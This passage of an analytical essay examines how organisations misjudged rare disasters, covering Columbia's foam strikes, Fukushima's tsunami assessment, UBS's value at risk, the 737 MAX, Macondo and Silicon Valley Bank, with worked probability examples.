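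The list was of little use for deciding what to fix first because 78% of its entries were in the highest classes. The classes also didn't measure likelihood. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that a Criticality 1 part that rarely fails can be less dangerous than several less critical parts that often fail together.

The list also worked badly for accidents that begin in one component and end in another. Suppose one engineer asks what happens to the tank when foam comes off. The tank may keep working. Another engineer asks how a wing panel might fail and considers age and poor installation. Both can answer correctly without considering that the foam might hit the panel.

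The chance of such an accident on one flight is roughly a × b × c, where:

- a is the chance that a large piece of foam comes off
- b is the chance that it then hits a vulnerable part of the orbiter
- c is the chance that the impact makes a fatal hole.

Tank engineers can estimate a, and heat-shield engineers can estimate c. But b depends on the airflow around the whole vehicle, so nobody who studies only one component will calculate it.

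The division of work at NASA made this harder. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the tank, while the Kennedy Space Center in Florida managed the tiles. In a paper published two years before Columbia was lost, Paté-Cornell and Dillon reported that researchers linked the two only after a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile. They argued that NASA needed to analyse the shuttle from the top down, starting with possible accidents and working back to their causes, and gave the example of debris from the tank's insulation hitting the tiles.

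As of 2001, NASA no longer required Boeing, the contractor responsible for hazard analysis, to analyse the shuttle as a whole. Boeing examined only the separate subsystems.

Hazard Report 37 did cover debris travelling from the tank to the orbiter, so the component list doesn't fully explain what went wrong. NASA had recorded the right danger but had no good estimate of how likely or severe the damage might be.

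### The 1990 tile study

NASA had already paid for part of that estimate. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and Paul Fischbeck completed a study of the heat-shield tiles. The published version, *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, describes how they divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

- A tile comes off because of debris or a poor bond.
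- Its neighbours then come off too.
- Heat burns through the orbiter's skin, given the size of the gap.
- A critical system underneath fails.

A risk analysis of the shuttle's tiles put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Debris accounted for about 40% of that risk, or 1 in 2,500. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk, so the average tile in that group was about 32 times as dangerous as the average tile elsewhere. NASA could use these estimates, unlike a criticality class, to decide which tiles to inspect most carefully.

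NASA's centres responded differently to the study. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), managers at Kennedy ran special tests on the most critical tiles. Paté-Cornell heard that Marshall had strengthened the foam's attachment to the tank, and that managers at the Johnson Space Center saw no reason to change tile maintenance. Two years after the study, NASA wrote to its authors praising the work, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the agency had never fully used it. The study was a finalist for a major operations research prize in 1993. SpaceDaily (2003) announced its re-release five days after the Columbia accident.

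The study covered the tiles, but the foam broke one of the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, so it would be unfair to say that NASA ignored a prediction of the disaster. A risk of 1 in 2,500 from debris also wouldn't have persuaded many managers to ground the fleet, since the study put the tiles' share of the shuttle's total risk at only about a tenth. The study was useful mainly because it gave NASA a calculation that engineers could extend to the panels and revise after each large strike.

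### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization comes to accept events that should not happen under its own rules. She developed it to explain the loss of Challenger in 1986, when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any erosion. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had come to regard this damage as an acceptable flight risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong" and was not evidence of safety.

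Engineers come to accept the danger in small steps. They find a little damage that the design doesn't allow, study it, and reasonably conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it. That amount of damage then becomes the standard for judging the next flight. If the damage later gets slightly worse, engineers compare it with the damage on the previous flight rather than with the original design rule.

Because foam did more damage than usual on shuttle mission STS-87, NASA spent nine flights trying to reduce the foam loss. It closed the anomaly once the losses returned to their earlier level, even though that level had broken the design rule since 1981.

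The main criticism of Vaughan's idea is that it can describe ordinary engineering just as well. Early specifications are partly guesses, and engineers should relax them when experience shows they are too strict. The shuttle's wing panels, for example, turned out to be far tougher than their specification required. If "deviance" means any departure from the original rules, it is also common in successful programs, and people may notice it only after an accident.

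This is a serious problem if the term is used to predict disasters, but there is a way to tell learning from drift in advance. Engineers who relax a rule should be able to name a test that could have shown the change to be unsafe. Before the accident, NASA had never fired a large piece of foam at a wing panel. The board did so afterward, and the damage ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole. NASA could have run the same test after STS-50 or STS-112.

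The idea also doesn't fully explain how managers behaved. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's final mission, had attended the STS-113 readiness review without questioning the argument for flying. During the mission she looked at the argument again and wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". If she already thought so at the review, at least one manager inside NASA's culture saw that the argument was weak and let it pass.

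### Whether a better record would have changed the decision

NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA could have lost support in the White House and Congress if it missed the date. At monthly briefings for the agency's head, more than half the slides were typically about the number of spare days before that launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

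Senior managers denied undue schedule pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the employees' account better supported. The Board concluded only that the schedule may have influenced the foam decision.

The tank office's answer was due 25 days after STS-113's planned launch. If managers had declared an anomaly and waited for that answer, the flight would have slipped into December. A delay beyond early December would have kept the space station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date.

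A more serious label might not have caused that delay. NASA had closed earlier anomalies on weak grounds and had flown with others still open. At the STS-113 review, participants chose the more serious of the two labels they considered, and the shuttle flew anyway. A test showing that foam could break a wing panel would have been much harder to dismiss.

At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle program controlled both the launch dates and the waivers from technical standards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent engineering body have sole power to grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund this body directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

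A better record might have made more difference after Columbia's launch, when taking the danger seriously would have required much less. Engineers requested pictures of the wing in orbit three times, but managers didn't pursue the requests. According to Spaceflight Now, the managers began the mission believing that foam wasn't a safety issue, a belief that the STS-113 review had recently reinforced. They expected engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, which was very difficult without pictures.

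NASA had handled a similar strike differently in 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. When analysts saw debris hit Atlantis during launch, mission control asked the crew to inspect the heat shield with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a tile, and its commander later said that a thick aluminium plate under the gap may have been all that prevented a burn-through.

Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so NASA would have needed pictures from military equipment or another source to find the hole. Finding it wouldn't have guaranteed the crew's survival, and NASA later rated a repair in orbit as high risk. But if managers had known before the seventh day that the damage could be catastrophic, NASA might have been able to launch Atlantis and reach the crew before their supplies ran out.

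## Estimating rare disasters from the historical record

The NASA manager who defended flying after STS-112 pointed out that foam had never seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights. UBS relied on about five years of steady prices, and TEPCO relied on centuries without a large recorded earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. All three treated the worst event on record as close to the worst that could happen. That assumption is safe only if the record is much longer than the usual gap between disasters, and all three records were too short.

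### What 400 years can miss

Suppose a very large tsunami hits a stretch of coast once in 1,000 years on average, with the same chance every year. The chance that a 400-year catalogue contains no such tsunami is 0.999^400, or about 67%, so an engineer who designs for the largest wave in the catalogue will probably design for a smaller one. The chance that at least one very large tsunami hits during a nuclear plant's 40-year life is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%.

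TEPCO's tsunami record covered about 400 years. The local tsunami heights in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, go back to 1611. The agency criticizes the plant's original designers for not allowing for events that recur about every 10,000 years. A 400-year record has a 96% chance of containing no such event.

### The civil engineers' method of 2002

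JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002), the standard that TEPCO used, tells engineers to do the following:

1. Divide the sea floor into areas and give each a model earthquake about as large as the biggest known there.
2. Check that the computer simulation reproduces the heights of past tsunamis.
3. Vary the position, depth and angles of each fault within reasonable limits, and simulate every version.
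4. Choose the version that brings the highest water to the plant, and add the average high tide.
5. Confirm that the results exceed the heights of past tsunamis at and around the site.

The design tsunami heights were on average twice the historical heights, so this method was more cautious than copying the record. *Tsunami Assessment for Risk Management at Nuclear Power Facilities in Japan* (Yanagisawa, Imamura and Sakakiyama, 2007) described the design tsunami as "the highest of all historical and possible future tsunamis at the site".

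The claim about future tsunamis depended on the first step. JSCE assumed that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, such as the Pacific coast, the largest earthquake in each area had already happened. Engineers did not vary the magnitude directly and relied on the other variations to cover uncertainty about it.

Even a small difference in magnitude matters a great deal because the scale is logarithmic. An earthquake's seismic moment M₀ is the product of the area of the fault that slips, the distance it slips, and the stiffness of the rock. The magnitude M is defined by log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5M + 9.1. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 therefore had about 16 times the moment of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and small changes to a fault's angle are unlikely to offset that difference.

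Older measurements can hide such differences. The U.S. National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that a once-common scale starts to level off at around magnitude 8, so the 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2 on it. JSCE avoided this problem by using the newer scale, but according to the study, the problem may have affected Japan's official hazard maps.

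TEPCO ran 145 simulations with the method in 2002. The highest simulated water level came from a model of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude the company had increased from 7.9 to 8. No simulation placed a large earthquake in the trench opposite the plant, so running more with the same earthquake locations would not have revealed that risk.

The dates in JSCE's appendix suggest that the useful record was shorter than it looked. In the eight areas along the Japan Trench and the southern Kurile Trench, the largest known tsunamis date from 1677, 1793, 1896, 1933, 1938, 1952, 1968 and 1978. If the catalogue covered 400 years evenly, about two of the eight should fall in 1896 or later, but six do, probably because many older tsunamis left no reliable measurements. JSCE warned that heights from before 1896 needed close examination, and let engineers discard the doubtful ones. Discarding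 them is good practice for testing a simulation, but it further shortens the record available for finding rare events.

### The quiet trench and the Jogan tsunami

TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* describes the trench off Fukushima as an area where "no tsunami had happened before and therefore there was no wave sources model". But a section of trench may be quiet because it cannot produce a large earthquake, or because it has not produced one yet.

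Suppose a trench has eight sections, and each produces a great earthquake once in 1,000 years on average. Over 400 years, the whole trench should have about three. Each section has a 67% chance of having none in that time, so on average about five of the eight will have no great earthquake on record, even though all eight are equally dangerous. The lack of a recorded great earthquake in one section is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, unless there is a geological reason to think it differs from its neighbours.

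The government's 2002 evaluation concluded that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, effectively treating the sections as alike. The Cabinet Office's Central Disaster Management Council disagreed in 2007. According to the IAEA, the council found it unclear whether planners could assume a tsunami source where no earthquake had occurred.

Low flood marks on the Fukushima coast seemed to support the council, but they were not entirely independent evidence. If no great earthquake has struck offshore for 400 years, the coast opposite will have no high flood marks from one. Some of the difference from the coast further north was real, though, because narrow inlets there make tsunamis higher, while Fukushima's coast is fairly straight.

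Sand left on the coastal plains by the Jogan tsunami of 869 provided evidence from before the catalogue began. Researchers reported in 2001 that large tsunamis there might recur every 800 to 1,100 years, and 1,132 years had already passed since Jogan.

JSCE did not use Jogan in its 2002 method because researchers knew little about the earthquake that caused it. That was defensible at the time. One group had put the source off Sanriku, far to the north, and another off Miyagi, with waves of only 2 to 4 metres on the Fukushima coast, below TEPCO's new design height. In 2008 a team led by Kenji Satake, who had served on the JSCE subcommittee, extended the possible source south to the sea off Fukushima. TEPCO ran Satake's model and calculated water heights of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi.

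TEPCO then looked for sand left by the Jogan tsunami at five places near its two Fukushima plants. It found some at the two northern sites and none at the three southern ones. The company thought the results didn't fit Satake's model well and called for more surveys. The southern result is weak evidence against a large wave, because a tsunami doesn't always leave a layer of sand, and erosion or farming can remove one.

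Even Satake's model did not predict the 2011 flood, since the modelled waves stayed below the 10-metre ground around Units 1 to 4. But they were well above the 4-metre level where the seawater pumps stood, and about 3 metres above the design height TEPCO adopted in 2009. The sand gave good reason to think that the design height was too low, but didn't establish how high it should be.

### How calm years lower value at risk

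A bank's price record can contain thousands of daily figures and still be too short to estimate rare losses. The example below uses monthly losses and a 90% value at risk (VaR) so that the numbers fit in a table. By definition, losses can exceed the VaR in no more than 10% of the months.

| Period used | Monthly losses, $ million | 90% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Latest ten months | 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 | $2 million |
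| Those ten months and the ten before | The losses above, plus 2, 1, 15, 22, 9, 3, 1, 0, 2, 1 | $9 million |

Both rows show the same portfolio. With the short period, one month in ten has a loss above $2 million, and with the longer one, two months in twenty have losses above $9 million. A desk with a VaR limit of $18 million could hold nine such portfolios under the first calculation but only two under the second. As bad months drop out of the look-back period, the desk can hold more without anyone changing the limit.

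UBS's losses exceeded its value at risk (VaR) on 11 days in the first quarter of 2008, according to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. A quarter has about 62 trading days, so losses should exceed a one-day 99% VaR on about 0.6 days per quarter. If the days were independent, the chance of 11 or more such days would be below 1 in 10 billion. They weren't independent, because bad days tend to cluster in a crisis, and a model that treats them as independent is a poor guide at such times.

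Calm prices may not explain all 11 days. UBS had just removed its American mortgage holdings from its VaR calculation, saying that VaR was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions". The change helped cut its ten-day VaR from 665 million francs to 306 million. If the bank compared this narrower figure with losses that still included mortgages, the mismatch would have caused some of the failures.

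*great ubs mea culpa* proposes counting market cycles instead of days and learning from crises in other products. Five years of daily prices give about 1,250 observations, but they may cover only part of one cycle. A bank with no record of a subprime collapse could still have studied how commercial mortgage securities behaved around 1990 or emerging markets in 1997 and 1998. It is difficult to decide which past crises are similar enough to count.

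Banks now also calculate a "stressed" VaR, which uses prices from a period of severe losses. *Market volatility weighs on UBS* reports that in one turbulent quarter the ordinary VaR component of UBS's market risk measure rose 52%, to $4.4 billion, while the stressed component rose 25%, to $7.3 billion. Before that quarter, the stressed component was about twice the ordinary one. Using stressed VaR makes a calm period less misleading, but it still depends on a crisis that has already happened.

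### What four harmless foam strikes can show

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four times that foam had come off a bipod ramp, and the shuttle had survived each time. If each such loss has a chance p of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving four is (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), so at 95% confidence, four harmless losses are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 53% each time.

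The same formula works for other records, if the chance of disaster stays constant and each trial is independent.

| Record without a disaster | Highest chance compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 losses of bipod foam | 53% per loss |
| 112 shuttle flights | 2.6% per flight |
| 400 years | 0.75% per year |
| 3,000 trials | 0.1% per trial |

Even the manager's 112 flights could not rule out a 1-in-38 chance per flight that foam would destroy the shuttle. For the tsunami catalogue, the corresponding figure is 0.75% a year, or 26% over a plant's 40 years.

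These figures are upper limits, and an engineer could fairly object that nobody believed foam had a 53% chance of destroying the shuttle. Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme estimate. It starts by assuming that every value of p is equally plausible, and after n safe trials it gives the chance of disaster on the next one as 1/(n + 2). After four safe trials, the estimate is 1 in 6, which is still far too high for a crewed flight.

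NASA could justify a lower figure only with other evidence, such as a test of what foam does to a wing. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, makes a similar point about TEPCO's Kashiwazaki plant. A 2007 earthquake shook the plant far harder than its designers had allowed for, without major damage to its safety systems. Epstein says safety "cannot be measured by an absence of accidents", because luck plays a large part. The plant's survival shows that it had some spare strength, but the shaking showed that its design limit was too low.

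### The case for relying on the record

People who disagree about a risk can check their claims against the historical record. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss an inconvenient danger, or for a critic to demand protection against anything imaginable. Volcanoes and meteorites can also cause tsunamis, but JSCE left them out because they cause far fewer than earthquakes do. Without some rule of this kind, a designer would struggle to explain why a wall should be 10 metres high and not 50.

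The 2002 method also worked well where the record included large events. At the Onagawa plant, further north, it gave a tsunami height of 13.6 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres. The IAEA concludes that the method could produce cautious estimates if engineers assumed the right earthquake source.

Cost is a good argument against building a wall high enough to stop every conceivable wave, but a weaker one against watertight doors and raised power supplies, which help against waves of many heights. The National Research Council accepts that such measures might not have been enough in 2011, but says they could have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power.

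JSCE later accepted much of this criticism. Its *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) says that the society knew too little about past tsunamis and had used the largest recorded one as the benchmark. The new method adds estimates of probability and calls for defence in depth, or several layers of protection so that a plant can survive if one fails. JSCE notes that a 1998 government guide to disaster planning had already called for considering the largest hypothetical earthquake tsunami alongside the largest historical one.

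### Longer records and extreme value theory

Geological evidence lengthens the record, but often not by enough. A perfect catalogue going back to 869 would still have had a 32% chance of missing a 1,000-year event by 2011, and an 89% chance of missing a 10,000-year one. Researchers can also use evidence from other places. Four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more had struck similar plate boundaries elsewhere in the previous century, and the National Research Council cites studies from 2007 and 2008 in which researchers thought one could happen at any such boundary. Japan's disaster planners don't seem to have used those studies.

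Extreme value theory tries to get more from the existing record. Statisticians take only the largest events, fit a curve to them, and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. For events above a high threshold u, a common formula is:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical amount by which events exceed the threshold, and ξ describes the tail, or how quickly larger events become rarer. If ξ is negative, events have a maximum possible size. If it is positive, very large events remain fairly likely. If it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

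Suppose waves above 2 metres reach a coast once every 20 years on average, and σ is 1.5 metres. The height that waves exceed once in 1,000 years then depends heavily on ξ:

| Value of ξ | 1,000-year wave |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5.5 metres |
| 0 | 7.9 metres |
| 0.3 | 13.2 metres |

A 400-year catalogue would contain about 20 waves above the threshold. With so few, the standard error of ξ is about 0.22 when its true value is near zero, so the data couldn't reliably distinguish these three cases. The method still improves on using the largest recorded wave, because it shows how uncertain the answer is. But it assumes that future events will come from the same process as past ones. It can't estimate what a section of trench with no recorded ruptures will do, and five calm years of prices contain little information about a crash.

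### When the model itself may be wrong

Every estimate depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when the chance of a mistake in that argument is larger than the probability it produces. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

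A mistake in a risk estimate may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. This rate is at best a rough guide to errors in safety studies, but it makes a reported risk of one in a billion hard to take literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

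TEPCO presented a less extreme figure of this kind at a conference in 2006, in a trial calculation that put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The company regarded this as a test of a new method, not as the actual frequency. Suppose a reviewer had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that the true yearly chance in that case was 1 in 1,000. The combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 9,000 using TEPCO's higher figure and 1 in 10,000 using its lower one. The tenfold range in TEPCO's result barely changes the total, because most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

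A mistake in a risk estimate could mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Even so, a flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. They describe a safety study for an American particle collider in which a problem with the evidence went unnoticed for five years. When other researchers corrected it, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original.

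The more serious weakness is that the reviewer has to guess both the chance that the model is wrong and the risk if it is. Someone who wants an alarming answer can choose high values for both. Ord and colleagues admit that the second number is especially hard to estimate. The guesses are easier to defend when there is a specific reason to doubt the model. TEPCO had a government evaluation that contradicted the assumption about the trench, as well as the Jogan sand. NASA had reason for doubt because it had never tested a large piece of foam against a wing panel.

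Ord and colleagues recommend having independent teams repeat the work, using arguments that don't share assumptions, and appointing a red team to look for a danger the main team may have missed. They also suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters. A bank does this when it counts the days on which losses exceed VaR. But if UBS had run that check only on the calm years it used to build its estimates, the model would probably have passed.

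## Four further disasters that test the classification

The main cases, Northern Rock, UBS, TEPCO and NASA, each illustrate one of the four labels well, so their fit is weak evidence for the classification. Four other disasters provide a fairer test.

| Disaster | What the organization had on record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | A fault in an automatic flight control function, rated "major" | Underscored |
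| Macondo blowout, 2010 | A well control problem, filed as a cost | Misclassified, and absent for the final decisions |
| Silicon Valley Bank run, 2023 | Interest-rate risk beyond the bank's own limits | Unmitigated, and arguably underscored later |
| Covid-19 in Britain, 2020 | Plans for an influenza pandemic | Open |

### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air.

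On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had considered this failure. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, describes the company's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The analysis listed "uncommanded MCAS" activation, including movement of the stabilizer as far as MCAS could push it, and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" rating meant a remote chance of an event that might weaken the crew's control or add to their workload.

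In choosing the rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorized procedure. In risk-register terms, "major" was a residual score, because Boeing had counted the pilots' response as a control.

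Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. On the real flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single problem in the simulator. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

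The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and a different crew landed it safely. They countered several movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. So Boeing had some basis for its assumption, but it was wrong to expect every crew to respond as well as some could.

Suppose a false reading sets off MCAS once in a million flights. If every crew recovers, there are no crashes. If one crew in ten fails, there is one crash in every ten million flights. Crew skill changes how often the failure destroys the aircraft, but doesn't make it any less catastrophic when that happens.

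In Boeing's defence, its assumptions matched guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and it used them for all its models. But following the guidance doesn't show that a score was high enough given the evidence. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents, and that the methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

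The MAX also gave pilots more to do than earlier models. According to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, moving the control column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer on every earlier Boeing. On the MAX, a pilot facing an MCAS fault also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds. The post argues that Boeing should have rated the hazard "hazardous".

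Boeing could have corrected the rating in March 2016, when it decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating. According to Bellamy (2019), the international review found that Boeing hadn't adequately evaluated the worst sensor failures. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing didn't fully explain to the FAA when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down.

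This case fits the "underscored" category well. The entry named the event precisely enough for an engineer to choose a control, such as comparing two sensors. A higher rating would also have changed what Boeing had to do, because the severity class determines the safety requirements for design, procedures and training. The FAA (2022) later listed the use of a single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabilizer as safety issues in the original design.

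### Macondo's 23 risks

BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The well team's risk register was a spreadsheet for anticipating risks and naming the people who would deal with them. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the register "did not include safety as an element" and covered only the effects of risks on time and cost.

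A federal investigation report published by BSEE, the American offshore safety regulator, corrects one detail: the form offered eight categories, including "health and safety". The team filed all 23 risks it identified under cost, production or schedule. It filed a well control problem, which can become a blowout, under "cost".

A reviewer needed to ask why none of the 23 risks listed for a deepwater well involved harm to people. Adding a safety category would not have helped, because the form already had one.

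The engineers may have been thinking of how such problems usually end. The previous December, gas and oil had entered a North Sea well where a rig was working. Transocean owned that rig and the Deepwater Horizon. The crew shut the well in time, but the incident caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost more than £5 million. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, so a delay of that length would have cost it about $6 million in rent. "Cost" fairly describes that outcome but not the worst credible one, so the entry was misclassified, much like TEPCO's tsunami entry.

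Correcting the category might not have prevented the blowout, because the team seems to have stopped using the register. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, testified that a register was in use throughout drilling, but the federal investigators found no risk analysis in it after 20 June 2009, ten months before the disaster.

BP's own rules made this easy, because a well plan had to pass a review by experts from outside the team before drilling, but no such review was required once drilling began. From then on, the team largely decided for itself when to analyse a risk. A formal process for managing changes still applied to departures from the approved well plan, but not to drilling procedures. The team used that process for three decisions after the Deepwater Horizon took over the well in February 2010.

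Almost every decision that the National Commission's investigators linked to the blowout came during drilling. In the eight days before the blowout, for example, BP's engineers repeatedly rewrote the procedure for sealing the well temporarily so the rig could leave. Their draft of 12 April didn't include a negative pressure test, which shows whether oil or gas is leaking into the well. They added the test two days later, but gave the crew little guidance on how to do it. The crew ran the test on the day of the blowout and misread the result.

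BP also used six centralizers when it could have used 21. Centralizers keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story, we'll probably be fine". He added that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation", but investigators found no calculation of either.

These late decisions had no entries, so Macondo needs two labels. It also shows a limit of the classification, which is based on what people wrote in a register and not on whether anyone still used it. If the team had filed all 23 risks correctly in June 2009, the register would have looked sound but still had no influence on the choices made the following April.

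It is hard to accept that BP's experienced engineers didn't need a spreadsheet to know that wells blow out. BP's head of safety made a similar argument in court, according to *The Cost of Catastrophe*, an account of the trial by the environmental group Healthy Gulf. But BP's internal review in 2008 had found that major hazards were "not fully understood by engineering or line operating personnel". Global News' *BP drilling manager didn't see deepwater drilling as high risk activity* reports that Jonathan Sprague, a BP drilling manager, testified that he hadn't considered Macondo high-risk and had thought the dangers of deepwater wells could be eliminated.

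### Silicon Valley Bank and the better-looking number

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of its customers' money into fixed-rate securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank measured this risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect its interest income, generally over the next year. The other, economic value of equity, is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, so it also captures longer-term losses. If rates rise by Δr, it changes by roughly:

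−(A × Dₐ − L × Dₗ) × Δr

A is the value of the assets and L is the value of the deposits. Dₐ and Dₗ are their durations, the percentage by which each loses value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have a duration because customers who leave their money at a low rate provide funding that becomes more valuable to the bank as other rates rise. The bank has to guess how long those customers will stay.

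A hypothetical bank shows how much the guess matters. It has $100 billion of assets with a duration of 5, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and interest rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion, or 41% |
| 4 | $5.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion, or 14% |

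If the bank's limit is a 25% fall, the bank breaches it under the first assumption but not the second, although its assets are the same in both rows.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when it assumed a longer duration for its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* uses the bank's internal charts to show that it had been outside its limits on economic value for most of the time since September 2020. The reported risk fell for a while after the change, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". The Federal Reserve thought the assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent, the customers were unusual and rates were rising fast.

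Meanwhile, the bank was removing hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because the bond market seemed to be signalling a recession, which might bring rates down. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept included only the income measure, and tested it only against a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. The board's main document therefore did not cover a rise in rates, while the board's risk committee was receiving reports that the bank had breached its limits on economic value.

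The bank also eased its liquidity stress test. At the end of August 2022, the test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days. Managers called this shortfall "operational". In October they changed two sets of assumptions, which together lowered the cash the test required by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve says their intent isn't clear, and the managers were also arranging to borrow more. The test still assumed that many withdrawals would come after the first 30 days. In the actual run, managers expected to lose another $100 billion on the second day.

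Until April 2022, the bank's own measure showed too much interest-rate risk and the bank did not control it adequately, so the risk was "unmitigated". After the change in assumptions, the entry looks "underscored", or scored too low, but that label applies only if a realistic score would have changed what the bank did. The bank had a more realistic score for years and didn't fix the problem, so "unmitigated" may be the better label throughout.

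Neither label captures what was unusual about Silicon Valley Bank. Unlike UBS, it had a measure that gave a warning, but it changed the measure's assumptions to make the risk look smaller, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Someone who saw only the figures after April 2022 could mistake this for an ordinary estimation error. To recognize what happened, they would also need the earlier figures and the reasons for the change.

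### Britain's plans for influenza

British officials had planned for an influenza pandemic for years before Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined these preparations. According to VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*, one of the flaws the inquiry found was that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

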